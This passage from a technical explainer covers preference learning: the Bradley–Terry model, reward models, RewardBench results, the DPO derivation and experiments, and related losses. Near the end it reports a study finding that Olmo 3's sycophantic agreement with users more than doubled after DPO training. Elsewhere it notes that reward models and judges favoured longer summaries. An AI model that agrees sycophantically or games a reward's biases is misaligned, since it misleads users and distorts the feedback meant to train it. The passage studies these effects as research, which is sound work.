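With $v_i=e^{r_i}$, this is the formula above. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo had already proposed it for chess in 1929. The psychologist Louis Thurstone's 1927 alternative uses the normal distribution instead of the sigmoid, and Bradley reports that the two give very similar results in practice.

One of his examples is a test of four variations of a product, with 372 comparisons. Maximum likelihood gives worths of 0.108, 0.519, 0.229 and 0.143. The predicted shares below follow from these worths:

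| Pair | Comparisons | Share preferring the first product | Predicted share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 140 | 20% | 17% |
| 1 and 3 | 54 | 28% | 32% |
| 1 and 4 | 57 | 40% | 43% |
| 2 and 3 | 63 | 73% | 69% |
| 2 and 4 | 58 | 81% | 78% |
| 3 and 4 | 0 | – | 62% |

Four worths, of which only three can vary freely, reproduce the five observed shares quite well, and a statistical test does not reject the model. They also predict the result for products 3 and 4, which no taster compared. A classifier with a separate probability for each pair would fit the first five rows perfectly but could not predict the last one. However, a single score per item cannot represent cyclic preferences.

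In another of Bradley's examples, two judges disagreed about roast pork from pigs on three diets. Each judge made ten comparisons involving each diet. The first judge preferred the first diet in one of its ten comparisons, and the second judge preferred it in seven. Pooling both judges' choices gives the diets worths of 0.25, 0.43 and 0.33, which are rather similar, although neither judge found the diets similar. Reward models usually pool people's choices in the same way, because the network receives the texts but not the identity of the person who chose.

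### What the choices leave undetermined

Multiplying all the worths by the same number changes no prediction, so Bradley and Terry required them to add up to 1. Adding the same number to every score also changes no prediction. Scores of 101.2 and 100.4 give the same probability, 0.690, and the same loss as scores of 1.2 and 0.4.

In preference data the constant can differ from prompt to prompt, because each record compares two answers to the same prompt. If an answer about leaves scores 1.2 and a poem written for another prompt scores 3, these scores are not evidence that the poem is better. The varying constant does little harm in later training. Adding $c(x)$ to every score for prompt $x$ adds $c(x)$ to the expected score of every policy on that prompt, so the best policy stays the same. However, comparing average scores between different sets of prompts is risky.

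The loss does depend on the size of the differences between scores. Doubling both scores in the example raises the probability from 0.690 to 0.832. With enough repeated choices on the same pair, the observed shares determine the right difference. But if tasters had always preferred products 2 and 3 to products 1 and 4, the estimated worths of 1 and 4 would have been zero, and their scores infinitely low. Most preference datasets are closer to this case, because each pair has only one label. A flexible enough network could keep lowering its training loss by widening every margin, including on pairs where people are evenly split.

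### From search results to summaries

A table of worths applies only to the items in the table. *Learning to Rank using Gradient Descent* (Burges, Shaked and colleagues, 2005) removed this limitation by computing the score with a neural network, RankNet. The data came from a web search engine and contained 17,004 queries with up to 1,000 documents each. The network turned 569 features of a query and a document into one number, so it could also score documents outside the training data. Training compared only documents returned for the same query, and the loss was the log loss on the sigmoid of the difference between their scores.

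Burges and colleagues also worked out that the odds multiply along a chain of comparisons, because differences between scores add up. If A beats B with probability 0.6 and B beats C with probability 0.6, the odds of A beating C are 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25, a probability of 0.69. They considered the Bradley–Terry model too restrictive because no set of worths makes A certain to beat B and B certain to beat C, but the difference hardly matters in practice because no finite scores do either.

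RankNet used learnt scores to order a fixed list of documents, while *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used them as the reward for an agent's behaviour. Contractors watched pairs of clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game, each lasting one or two seconds, and chose the better clip. A clip's score was the sum of the rewards predicted for its steps. When a contractor judged the two clips equally good, the target for each was one half.

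Christiano and colleagues made one change to the formula, because people sometimes press the wrong button even when one clip is obviously better. They assumed that 10% of the choices were random, so the probability becomes $0.9\,\sigma(d)+0.05$ for a score difference $d$. If a person rejects a clip that the model scores ten points higher, the ordinary loss is 10.0, but the modified loss is 3.0, its maximum, so a single mistake has much less influence on the scores.

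Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, applied the method to language models that summarise Reddit posts. They had to get one number out of a network built to produce one logit for every token in its vocabulary. The last layer of such a network converts an internal vector $h$ into those logits. They started from a model fine-tuned on human summaries and added a new layer with a single output,

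$$r_\theta(x,y)=u\cdot h(x,y)+b,$$

where the weights $u$ start out random and trainers usually take $h$ at the last token of the answer. The network has then processed the whole prompt and answer. The constant $b$ cancels in every difference, so the loss does not constrain it. After training, Stiennon and colleagues shifted the scores so that the human summaries averaged zero.

The released dataset contains 64,832 comparisons. Doubling the training data raised the reward model's accuracy on validation pairs by about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling the model's size raised it by about 1.8. The reward model's scores contained information that the SFT model's probabilities lacked. On pairs of summaries from models trained with human feedback, the reward model agreed with people 62% of the time, while the summary with the higher probability under the SFT model was the one people preferred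 at most half the time.

When labellers made small edits to improve a summary, the larger reward model preferred the edited version 82.8% of the time, close to the 84.1% of other human evaluators. When the edits made the summary shorter, the reward model preferred the edited version 62.6% of the time and the evaluators 76.4%. The reward model had learnt to favour longer summaries, probably because they often won in the training data, and its average accuracy does not show this bias.

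### InstructGPT: from rankings to pairs

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) extended the method from summaries to the wide range of requests from OpenAI's customers. OpenAI called the resulting models InstructGPT. About forty contractors did the labelling, and the reward model's training set had 33,207 prompts.

To collect comparisons faster, Ouyang and colleagues showed a labeller between four and nine answers and asked for a ranking. A ranking of $K$ answers contains $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, so four answers give 6 pairs and nine give 36. They dropped ties. The loss for one prompt is the average over its pairs:

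$$-\frac{1}{K(K-1)/2}\sum_{(w,l)}\log\sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w)-r_\theta(x,y_l)\big).$$

When the researchers shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the model overfitted within a single pass. Each answer in a ranking of nine appears in eight pairs, so one pass uses the same text in up to eight separate training steps. They therefore put all the pairs from a prompt into the same step, and both accuracy and log loss on validation data improved considerably. This also required less computation, since nine scores are enough to compute the losses for all 36 pairs.

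The overfitting also shows that the maximum likelihood derivation is only approximate here, because it treats choices as independent. The 36 pairs in a ranking of nine all come from one person's ordering, and the eight comparisons between neighbours determine the rest. Averaging the loss within each prompt at least stops a ranking of nine from counting six times as much as a ranking of four.

The labellers' instructions also shaped the target. Labellers had to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness when they labelled the training data. Ouyang and colleagues reversed this order for the final evaluation because they cared more about truthfulness and harmlessness. Even a reward model with the lowest possible loss would have predicted choices made under the earlier instructions.

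### How predictable people's choices are

Ouyang and colleagues tested whether the reward model had learnt only the habits of particular people. They divided the labellers into five groups, trained the model on labels from four and tested it on the fifth. Accuracy was 72.4% for labellers in the training groups and 69.6% for those in the group left out. (An appendix to the paper swaps the two figures, but the main text's version is more plausible.) So most of what the model had learnt carried over to new labellers, at least to ones who had passed the same selection process.

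The labellers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. Members of a separate team, which produced no training data, agreed with each other 77.3% of the time. In the summarisation project, labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time.

A reward model can predict labellers' choices more often than labellers agree with each other, so the figures of 72.4% and 72.6% don't show that the reward model was about as accurate as possible. Let $m$ be the share of labellers who prefer the more popular answer in a pair. Two labellers chosen at random agree with probability $m^2+(1-m)^2$, while a model that always predicts the more popular answer is right with probability $m$. If $m$ is 0.7, labellers agree 58% of the time, but the model can be right 70% of the time.

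If labellers choose independently, an agreement rate of 72.6% is consistent with a best possible accuracy anywhere from 72.6% to about 84%. It is about 84% if every pair splits labellers about 84 to 16, and 72.6% if labellers are unanimous on 45% of the pairs and evenly split on the rest. The overall agreement rate is therefore not enough to determine whether the InstructGPT reward model was at the limit or about eleven points below it.

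### Reward models on benchmarks

Researchers now compare reward models on shared test sets. *RewardBench* (2024), an early one, consists of prompts with one chosen and one rejected answer, covering chat, reasoning and safety. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is considerably harder. It has 1,865 prompts in six areas, and in most of them the reward model must score the one correct answer above three wrong ones, so guessing scores 25% on these prompts. A model that ranked 90% of individual pairs correctly, with independent errors, would pass only 73% of them.

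The best model in Malik and colleagues' results, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, averaged 84.1%. It scored 98.4% on recognising the answer that stayed on topic, 77.6% on mathematics and 66.3% on precise instructions, such as answering without the letter u. Unlike with InstructGPT, a second pass through the training data did not always make the reward model worse. Eight of the eighteen best reward models that Malik and colleagues trained themselves had gone through the data twice.

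These percentages aren't comparable with InstructGPT's 72.4%, because most labels in *RewardBench 2* depend on whether an answer is correct or follows the instructions rather than on which answer somebody liked. For instance, a program checks whether an answer contains the letter u. Such labels leave little room for reasonable disagreement, so the highest possible accuracy should be close to 100%.

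Accuracy remains lower on human preferences. *R-Align* (2026) tested generative reward models, which write an assessment before giving a verdict, on the human preference dataset HelpSteer3. Their accuracy levelled off between 73% and 76%, only slightly above the InstructGPT figure. We would expect such a small difference if disagreement between people sets much of the limit on accuracy, although the prompts and labellers were different.

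### Whether accuracy predicts usefulness

The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-N sampling, in which a language model writes several answers and the user receives the one with the highest score. Malik and colleagues tried this with 113 reward models and sixteen answers per prompt. The reward models' accuracy on their benchmark correlated (0.87) with the quality of the answers they selected on tasks such as mathematics, coding and factual questions.

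The results were different with reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues used 17 of the reward models to train the same language model with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common algorithm. The lowest-scoring reward models gave worse results, but those that scored between 49.8% and 68.5% on the benchmark led to about the same performance. Some of the most accurate reward models did badly. These either started from a different fine-tuned model than the one in training (Llama Instruct instead of Tulu, though both share a base model) or had been trained on a different kind of prompt. Malik and colleagues found the same pattern with other benchmarks.

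Part of the explanation is that best-of-N and accuracy both depend only on the order of the scores, while reinforcement learning also depends on the differences between them. If a policy gives two answers equal probability and a reward model scores them 1.2 and 0.4, the gradient of the expected reward with respect to the logit between them is 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2. With scores of 0.44 and 0.40, the order is the same but the gradient is 0.01. Trainers can easily correct a scale that is too small on every prompt, but not one that is too small only on some. Malik and colleagues cite work by Noam Razin and others, who found that training depends on the variance of the scores given to a policy's answers as well as on accuracy. The policy also changes during training and begins to write answers unlike those in the test pairs, and raising the scores of such answers further can make them worse.

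Other studies also find a weak connection between a reward model's benchmark score and results after training. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports that, among the top models of the time, a higher *RewardBench* score went with worse results after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In *R-Align*, accuracy on HelpSteer3 correlated at only 0.366 with performance after RLHF. The accuracies lay within three points of each other, so chance could have changed their order. But on the same benchmark, the paper's own measure, which also considers whether the written assessment is sound, correlated at 0.947.

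*Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models can follow individual users' preferences, reports that its scores have a rank correlation of 0.26 with best-of-N results and 0.37 with PPO results. For two earlier personalised benchmarks, the correlations were between 0.03 and 0.14. All these coefficients are odd multiples of 1/35, as they must be when six models are ranked. The comparison therefore probably rests on six models, and with so few, even 0.37 could easily be chance.

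The evidence supports using accuracy on held-out pairs to reject poor reward models and to choose one for best-of-N sampling. Accuracy is a much weaker guide to which of several good reward models will work best in reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own language model, instead of downloading the top scorer.

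## Direct preference optimization: training the language model as the classifier

Developers who use a reward model train it first, then train the language model by reinforcement learning on its scores. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) showed in *Direct Preference Optimization* how to avoid both the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. Their method, DPO, trains the language model directly on preference pairs with the ordinary log loss. They derived it by rearranging the objective that the reinforcement-learning stage is meant to maximise.

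### The objective with a KL penalty

For a score $r(x,y)$, a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and a positive number $\beta$, reinforcement learning from human feedback looks for the policy that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big),$$

averaged over prompts. The first term favours answers with high scores. The second is a penalty for moving away from the reference model, which is usually the SFT model that training starts from, and $\beta$ sets its size. The policy comes first in the divergence, which is therefore an average, over the answers that the policy writes, of the log-ratio $\log\big(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$.

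The penalty has two purposes, according to Rafailov and colleagues. It keeps the policy's answers similar to those in the reward model's training data, because the reward model is accurate only on such answers. It also preserves variety, since a policy trained only to maximise the score would write the single highest-scoring answer every time.

Gradient descent cannot maximise this objective directly because the policy's answers consist of discrete tokens, and the score of a finished text has no derivative with respect to the probabilities that produced it. The standard solution is PPO, with the score minus $\beta$ times the log-ratio as the reward. PPO requires developers to keep several models in memory and generate new text throughout training.

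### The best policy in closed form

The objective does have an exact solution on paper. Take one prompt and, for brevity, leave it out of the formulas. Both terms are averages over the policy's answers, so they combine into one:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[r(y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right].$$

Dividing by $-\beta$ turns the search for a maximum into a search for the minimum of

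$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}-\frac{r(y)}{\beta}\right].$$

Now define a new distribution,

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta},\qquad Z=\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

The normalising term $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives $\log\pi_{\text{ref}}+r/\beta=\log\pi^*+\log Z$, and substituting this into the previous expression leaves

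$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi^*(y)}\right]-\log Z=\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)-\log Z.$$

The last term does not depend on the policy, and the divergence is zero only when $\pi=\pi^*$. The best policy is therefore $\pi^*$, a result that Rafailov and colleagues took from earlier work.

The formula multiplies each answer's reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales. Suppose that the question about yellow leaves has only two possible answers, the short one on chlorophyll with a score of 1.2 and the one about gardening with a score of 0.4. Then the odds in favour of the chlorophyll answer grow by a factor of $e^{0.8/\beta}$:

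| $\beta$ | Factor | Best probability of the chlorophyll answer if the reference gives it 0.5 | The same if the reference gives it 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.2 | 0.69 | 0.20 |
| 0.4 | 7.4 | 0.88 | 0.45 |
| 0.1 | 2,981 | 0.9997 | 0.997 |

When $\beta$ is large and the reference model strongly favours the lower-scoring answer, the optimal policy usually writes that answer too, because the objective rewards a high score but penalises distance from the reference model.

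### From the policy back to the score

For real language models, nobody can compute $Z$, because it sums over every text the model could write. Rafailov and colleagues avoided this problem by reading the formula in the other direction. Solved for the score, it becomes

$$r(y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}+\beta\log Z.$$

The Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between the scores of two answers to the same prompt. The term $\beta\log Z$ is the same for both answers, so it cancels:

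$$P(y_1\succ y_2)=\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_2)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)}\right).$$

This equation holds for the best policy. DPO puts the policy in training, $\pi_\theta$, in its place and chooses the parameters by maximum likelihood. With the prompts written out again, the loss is

$$\mathcal L_{\text{DPO}}(\theta)=-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_{w,i}\mid x_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{w,i}\mid x_i)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_{l,i}\mid x_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{l,i}\mid x_i)}\right).$$

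Compared with the training of a reward model, only the score has changed:

| | Reward model | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Preference pairs | Preference pairs |
| Score of an answer | $u\cdot h(x,y)+b$, from an added output layer | $\beta\log\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ |
| Predicted probability of the choice | Sigmoid of the margin | Sigmoid of the margin |
| Loss | Log loss | Log loss |
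| Result | A model that grades answers | A model that writes answers |

Rafailov and colleagues call the new score an implicit reward. It measures how much more likely an answer is under the model being trained than under the reference model, so a bland reply that was already very probable before training has no advantage over a rare one.

Rafailov and colleagues prove that scores of this form can express every preference that the free scores of a reward model can, provided that the reference model gives every answer a positive probability. Adding a constant for each prompt doesn't change the preferences, and among reward functions that differ only by such constants, exactly one is $\beta$ times a log-ratio, the one for which $Z=1$ on every prompt. However, the proof allows $\pi$ to be any probability distribution, and a network with a limited number of parameters can represent only some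 of them.

### One preference pair in numbers

Let $\beta=0.1$, and suppose that for some prompt the reference model gives the preferred answer a log-probability of −42 and the rejected answer −44, each summed over the answer's tokens. At the start of training, the policy is a copy of the reference model, so both log-ratios are zero. The margin is therefore zero too, and the loss is $\log 2\approx 0.693$, as it is for every pair at this point.

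Suppose that after some training the policy gives the preferred answer −40 and the rejected answer −45:

| | Reference | Policy | Log-ratio | Score ($\beta$ × log-ratio) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred answer | −42 | −40 | 2 | 0.2 |
| Rejected answer | −44 | −45 | −1 | −0.1 |

The margin is 0.3, the predicted probability of the person's choice is $\sigma(0.3)=0.574$, and the loss is 0.554. Even this small margin reflects a large change in the policy. The preferred answer has become about 7 times as likely as before and the rejected one less than half as likely, so the odds of the preferred answer over the rejected one have risen by a factor of 20. With $\beta=0.1$, a margin of 0.8, as in the reward-model example, would require the odds to rise by a factor of nearly 3,000.

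The loss depends only on the difference, so log-probabilities of −43 and −48 would give the same 0.554, even though the preferred answer would then be less likely than at the start.

A trainer needs four log-probabilities for each pair, two from the policy and two from the reference model. The reference model never changes, so a trainer can compute its log-probabilities in a single pass over the data before training begins. According to Lambert's chapter *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, in his book on reinforcement learning from human feedback, this reduces peak memory by 50%.

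### The gradient and its weight

The gradient of the log loss with respect to the margin $m$ is again the prediction minus the target, $\sigma(m)-1$, which equals $-\sigma(-m)$. By the chain rule, the gradient for one pair is

$$\nabla_\theta\,\ell=-\beta\,\sigma(-m)\Big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\Big].$$

A gradient descent step therefore pushes the log-probability of the preferred answer up and that of the rejected answer down. The first push is an ordinary SFT step on the preferred answer, and the second is a reversed SFT step on the rejected answer. Both have weight $\beta\,\sigma(-m)$.

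The factor $\sigma(-m)$ is the probability that the model gave to the choice the person didn't make. It is 0.5 at the start of training and 0.426 at the margin of 0.3 in the example. If the scores order a pair wrongly, with a margin of −3, the factor is 0.953, and with a margin of 3 it is only 0.047. Most of the training effort thus goes to pairs that the scores order wrongly or hardly separate. (An appendix to the DPO paper has the signs inside the sigmoid reversed, which would put the most weight on correctly ordered pairs. The formula in the main text is the right one.)

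"Wrongly" here refers to the scores, not the probabilities. A second pair might have reference log-probabilities of −50 for the preferred answer and −44 for the rejected one. The model is then about 400 times more likely to write the rejected answer, but at the start of training this pair has the same weight as the first.

Rafailov and colleagues also tried training without the weight. This method, called unlikelihood training, raises $\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)$ and lowers $\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)$. A log-probability has no lower limit, so the objective can always improve by making the rejected answer even less likely, and the push never weakens. On summaries of Reddit posts, the resulting model wrote the word "when" over and over. Rafailov and colleagues conclude that the weighting is important. But the reference model enters the DPO gradient only through the weight, so removing the weight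 also removes the reference model, and the experiment cannot separate the two effects.

### The experiments of 2023

The original experiments used models with at most 6 billion parameters. In the first, the model received the first few words of a film review and had to continue it in a positive tone. An existing sentiment classifier served as the true reward, so the reward was known exactly, unlike in work with human judges. The researchers sampled four continuations for each of 25,000 openings and used the classifier to choose the preferred one in each of the six possible pairs, which gave 150,000 comparisons.

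They then did 22 training runs with several methods and settings, measuring the average reward and the KL divergence from the reference model every 100 steps. DPO had the highest reward at every level of divergence. It even did better than a version of PPO that received the classifier's true scores instead of those of a learnt reward model.

PPO with the true scores lost to DPO because it failed to reach its own optimum. Its objective is maximised by the best policy in closed form, and no policy can have a higher reward at the same divergence. The experiment is good evidence that DPO was easier to optimise than these two PPO implementations, in a task with short texts and noise-free labels.

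The second task was to summarise Reddit posts, using human comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues had collected. OpenAI's language model GPT-4 judged whether each model's summary was better than one written by a person. DPO's summaries won about 61% of the time and PPO's 57%, both at a sampling temperature of 0, where the model always takes the most probable token. At higher temperatures, which make the choice of tokens more random, PPO's win rate fell as low as that of the model without fine-tuning, while DPO's fell much less. SFT on the preferred summaries, which uses the same data as DPO but ignores the rejected summaries, hardly improved on the starting model. This suggests that the rejected summaries supply most of the useful information.

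Rafailov and colleagues also compared DPO and PPO summaries directly, and here the result depended on the judge:

| Judge | Share of comparisons in which DPO beat PPO |
|---|---|
| GPT-4, asked which summary covers the important points better | 47% |
| GPT-4, asked also to consider conciseness | 54% |
| People | 58% |

When given the simpler question, GPT-4 favoured longer and more repetitive summaries than people did. The researchers therefore used the question about conciseness for their main results, including the 61% and 57%. The human figure comes from 272 responses, which gives a margin of error of about six percentage points if the responses are independent. People probably preferred the DPO summaries, but the size of the advantage is uncertain.

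The same two models also summarised news articles, which neither had seen in training. DPO beat the human-written summaries 36% of the time and PPO 26%.

The third task was dialogue, with 170,000 conversations from Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset. The model that had written the answers wasn't available, so the researchers first fine-tuned another model on the preferred answers and used it as the reference. GPT-4 judged DPO's answers better than the preferred answers in the dataset, which no other method using a similar amount of computation achieved. DPO did about as well as best-of-N sampling with 128 answers per prompt. The researchers also tried a PPO model that others had trained on the same dataset, but found no prompt or sampling temperature at which it beat Pythia-2.8B, the base model they had started their own training from. They therefore treated best-of-N sampling as a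 rough stand-in for PPO.

### When DPO reaches the same optimum

The derivation shows that DPO and the KL-penalised objective have the same solution under five conditions. People's choices must follow the Bradley–Terry model for some true reward $r^*$. The reference model must give every answer a positive probability, and the network must be able to represent the best policy. There must be enough choices to determine the true share that favours each answer in every pair, and training must reach the minimum of the loss.

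Log loss is a strictly proper scoring rule, so at that minimum the predicted probability for each pair equals the true share. The margin is then $r^*(x,y_w)-r^*(x,y_l)$, and the policy has the same odds between the two answers as $\pi^*$. The comparisons determine the whole policy only if they link all the possible answers to a prompt, directly or through other answers. Real datasets contain only a few answers per prompt, and the loss does not directly constrain the probabilities of the rest.

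Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argue that a further condition is necessary. Write $\delta_\pi$ for the log-probability of the preferred answer minus that of the rejected one under a policy $\pi$, and $d$ for the preferred answer's true score minus the rejected one's. The closed form implies

$$\delta_{\pi^*}=\delta_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}+\frac{d}{\beta}.$$

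If the reference model strongly favours the rejected answer, $\delta_{\pi^*}$ can be negative, so even the best policy is more likely to write the rejected answer. In the first row of the table, for example, the reference gives the chlorophyll answer a probability of 0.1, and the best policy gives it only 0.20. According to Yang and colleagues, the two methods pursue the same objective if and only if $\delta_{\pi^*}$ is positive for every pair. Otherwise, they argue, DPO keeps raising $\delta_\pi$ past the value that is best under the original objective.

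That argument leaves out the people who choose the other answer. With scores of 1.2 and 0.4, the Bradley–Terry model implies that 69% of people prefer the chlorophyll answer and 31% the gardening answer. The DPO loss for $\beta=1$ is then as follows:

| Policy's probability of the chlorophyll answer | Margin | Average loss if 69% of people prefer it | Loss if everybody prefers it |
|---|---|---|---|
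| 0.10 (the reference) | 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 0.20 (the best policy) | 0.8 | 0.619 | 0.371 |
| 0.50 | 2.2 | 0.787 | 0.105 |
| 0.90 | 4.4 | 1.375 | 0.012 |

When the data contain both kinds of choice in the right proportion, the loss is lowest at the best policy, even though $\delta_{\pi^*}$ is negative there. When all the choices go the same way, the loss keeps falling as the margin grows. This would also happen if the reference model had started at 0.5 and the condition of Yang and colleagues had held. So agreement between the two optima depends on whether the labels reflect how divided people are, not on the sign of $\delta_{\pi^*}$.

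Most datasets have one label per pair, which puts them in the last column unless the network learns from similar pairs that people disagree. A reward model has the same weakness, but its scores are finite by the time the KL penalty acts on them. DPO has no separate penalty and never computes a KL divergence during training. Lambert writes that $\beta$ fixes the distance from the reference model because DPO moves towards the exact solution for that $\beta$. One-sided labels have no finite solution, so the learning rate and the length of training must also affect how far the policy moves from the reference model.

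Yang and colleagues are right that a policy can lower its DPO loss on a pair and still be more likely to write the rejected answer than the chosen one, because the loss measures progress relative to the reference model. They concede that reinforcement learning with the same penalty can also end with such a policy, but think the problem is easier to notice there. The gradient weight $\sigma(-m)$ makes it harder for DPO to reverse the policy's preference, because it shrinks as the margin $m$ grows. If $\delta_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}=-47$ and $\beta=0.1$, the margin is 4.7 by the time the two answers are equally likely, and the weight has fallen from 0.5 to about 0.009.

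Such values of $\delta_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}$ are common. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct as the reference model and $\beta=0.1$, 45.5% of the pairs in a public dataset violated the condition. The standard deviation of $\delta_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}$ was 46.7, while the correction from the reward, the last term in the equation for $\delta_{\pi^*}$, averaged only 0.20. That average corresponds to a score difference of 0.02, or a preference of 50.5% to 49.5%. Such a weak preference is implausible, so the scores were probably on the wrong scale for the Bradley–Terry model. If $\delta_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}$ is approximately normally distributed, a more realistic difference of 0.8 on every pair would still leave roughly 39% of the pairs violating the condition.

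However, a good policy can also produce violations. A good, detailed answer can easily be less probable than a short, poor one simply because it has more tokens.

To test the effect of a bad reference model, Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on the rejected answers from 20%, 30% or 40% of the data, then ran DPO on the rest. On AlpacaEval 2, where a language model compares answers with those of a fixed competitor, DPO's length-corrected win rate was between 15% and 18%. Their own method, constrained preference optimization (CPO), scored between 24% and 28%. CPO subtracts an amount from the margin, so the loss stays high until the policy has moved further towards the preferred answer.

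CPO reached 34% with an undamaged reference model and the same judge, so the damaged reference lowered its score too, although the smaller amount of training data may explain part of the drop. A simpler correction, which replaced negative values of $\delta_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}$ with zero, reached only 24% with the undamaged reference. If negative values were the main weakness of DPO, this correction should have achieved most of CPO's result. The experiments are clearer evidence for choosing a good reference model than for the theory of why DPO fails.

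### Where current training recipes use DPO

DPO appeared in May 2023 but took some months to catch on, because people first had to discover that it needs surprisingly low learning rates. Lambert dates its breakthrough to October 2023, with the model Zephyr-β. Llama 3 Instruct, Nemotron 4 340B, Tülu 2 and Tülu 3 also used DPO or a variant of it.

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents a recent training recipe in detail. It covers a family of language models with 7 and 32 billion parameters from the Allen Institute for AI, which released the data and code for every stage. (Lambert is one of the main contributors.) The Think models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the Instruct models answer directly. Both are trained with SFT, then DPO, and then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which the reward comes largely from checks such as whether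 a mathematical result is correct. Tülu 3, from late 2024, has the same three stages. DPO here prepares a model for reinforcement learning rather than replacing it.

Ettinger and colleagues report that the Think models improved at each of the three stages, and that DPO improves reasoning beyond what SFT alone achieves. For the Instruct models, they also adjusted the lengths of the answers in the preference data to encourage concise replies. They trained a third group, RL-Zero, by applying reinforcement learning to the base model without SFT or DPO.

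People no longer make most of the choices in preference data, as they did in 2023. In many of the Olmo 3 pairs, the preferred answer comes from Qwen 3 32B and the rejected one from Qwen 3 0.6B, a model about fifty times smaller. The label depends only on which model wrote each answer. Lambert reports that the developers of SmolLM3, another open model from 2025, independently arrived at the same pairing.

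The idea behind these pairs comes from *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025), which proposes that preference training can work even when the preferred answers are not especially good, as long as they are clearly better than the rejected ones. To test this, the paper trained an 8-billion-parameter model on data from an existing preference recipe, modified to avoid using any model with more than 3 billion parameters to write or judge answers. The results nearly matched those of the original recipe. SFT on such weak answers would train the model to imitate them, whereas the DPO loss depends only on the comparison.

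This kind of data changes the theoretical interpretation, because the Bradley–Terry model describes people who sometimes disagree, whereas here the larger model's response is always preferred. A low loss then shows that the policy's log-ratios distinguish the larger model's writing from the smaller model's, and any consistent difference between the two can help lower the loss.

Some evidence suggests that this has side effects. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) found that Olmo 3 7B's rate of sycophantic agreement with users more than doubled after the DPO stage and stayed high through reinforcement learning. The DPO data contained 125,000 pairs chosen by model size, 125,000 pairs in which GPT-4.1 selected the better and the worse answer from a pool of 23 models, and 10,000 pairs from longer conversations. Training only on the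 pairs judged by GPT-4.1 led to less sycophantic agreement than training only on the pairs chosen by model size.

*WildTrace* (2026) repeated the DPO stage with its own settings, training the 7-billion-parameter SFT model for one pass over the Olmo 3 preference data with a learning rate of one millionth and $\beta=5$. Rafailov and colleagues used the same learning rate but a default $\beta$ of 0.1. With summed log-probabilities and $\beta=5$, the pair in the numerical example would have a margin of 15 and a loss of almost zero. Values of $\beta$ are comparable only between implementations that compute log-probabilities in the same way, since averaging log-probabilities over an answer's tokens instead of summing them makes the margins much smaller.

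## Hinge, squared and other losses on the same pairs

DPO applies log loss to a margin built from log-ratios, but log loss is only one of several surrogates for counting mistakes. Tang and colleagues worked out which preference method results from each of the others. Write

$$\rho=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}$$

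for the difference between the two log-ratios, so that the margin is $m=\beta\rho$. Their family of methods, generalized preference optimization (GPO), minimises the average of $f(m)$ over the preference pairs. Choosing a classification loss means choosing $f$.

### Six losses on one margin

| Loss | $f(m)$ | $m=-3$ | $m=0$ | $m=1$ | $m=3$ | Preference method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic (log loss) | $\log(1+e^{-m})$ | 3.049 | 0.693 | 0.313 | 0.049 | DPO |
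| Hinge | $\max(0,1-m)$ | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | SLiC |
| Squared | $(m-1)^2$ | 16 | 1 | 0 | 4 | IPO |
| Exponential | $e^{-m}$ | 20.086 | 1 | 0.368 | 0.050 | – |
| Truncated quadratic | $\max(0,1-m)^2$ | 16 | 1 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Savage | $1/(1+e^{m})^2$ | 0.907 | 0.250 | 0.072 | 0.002 | – |

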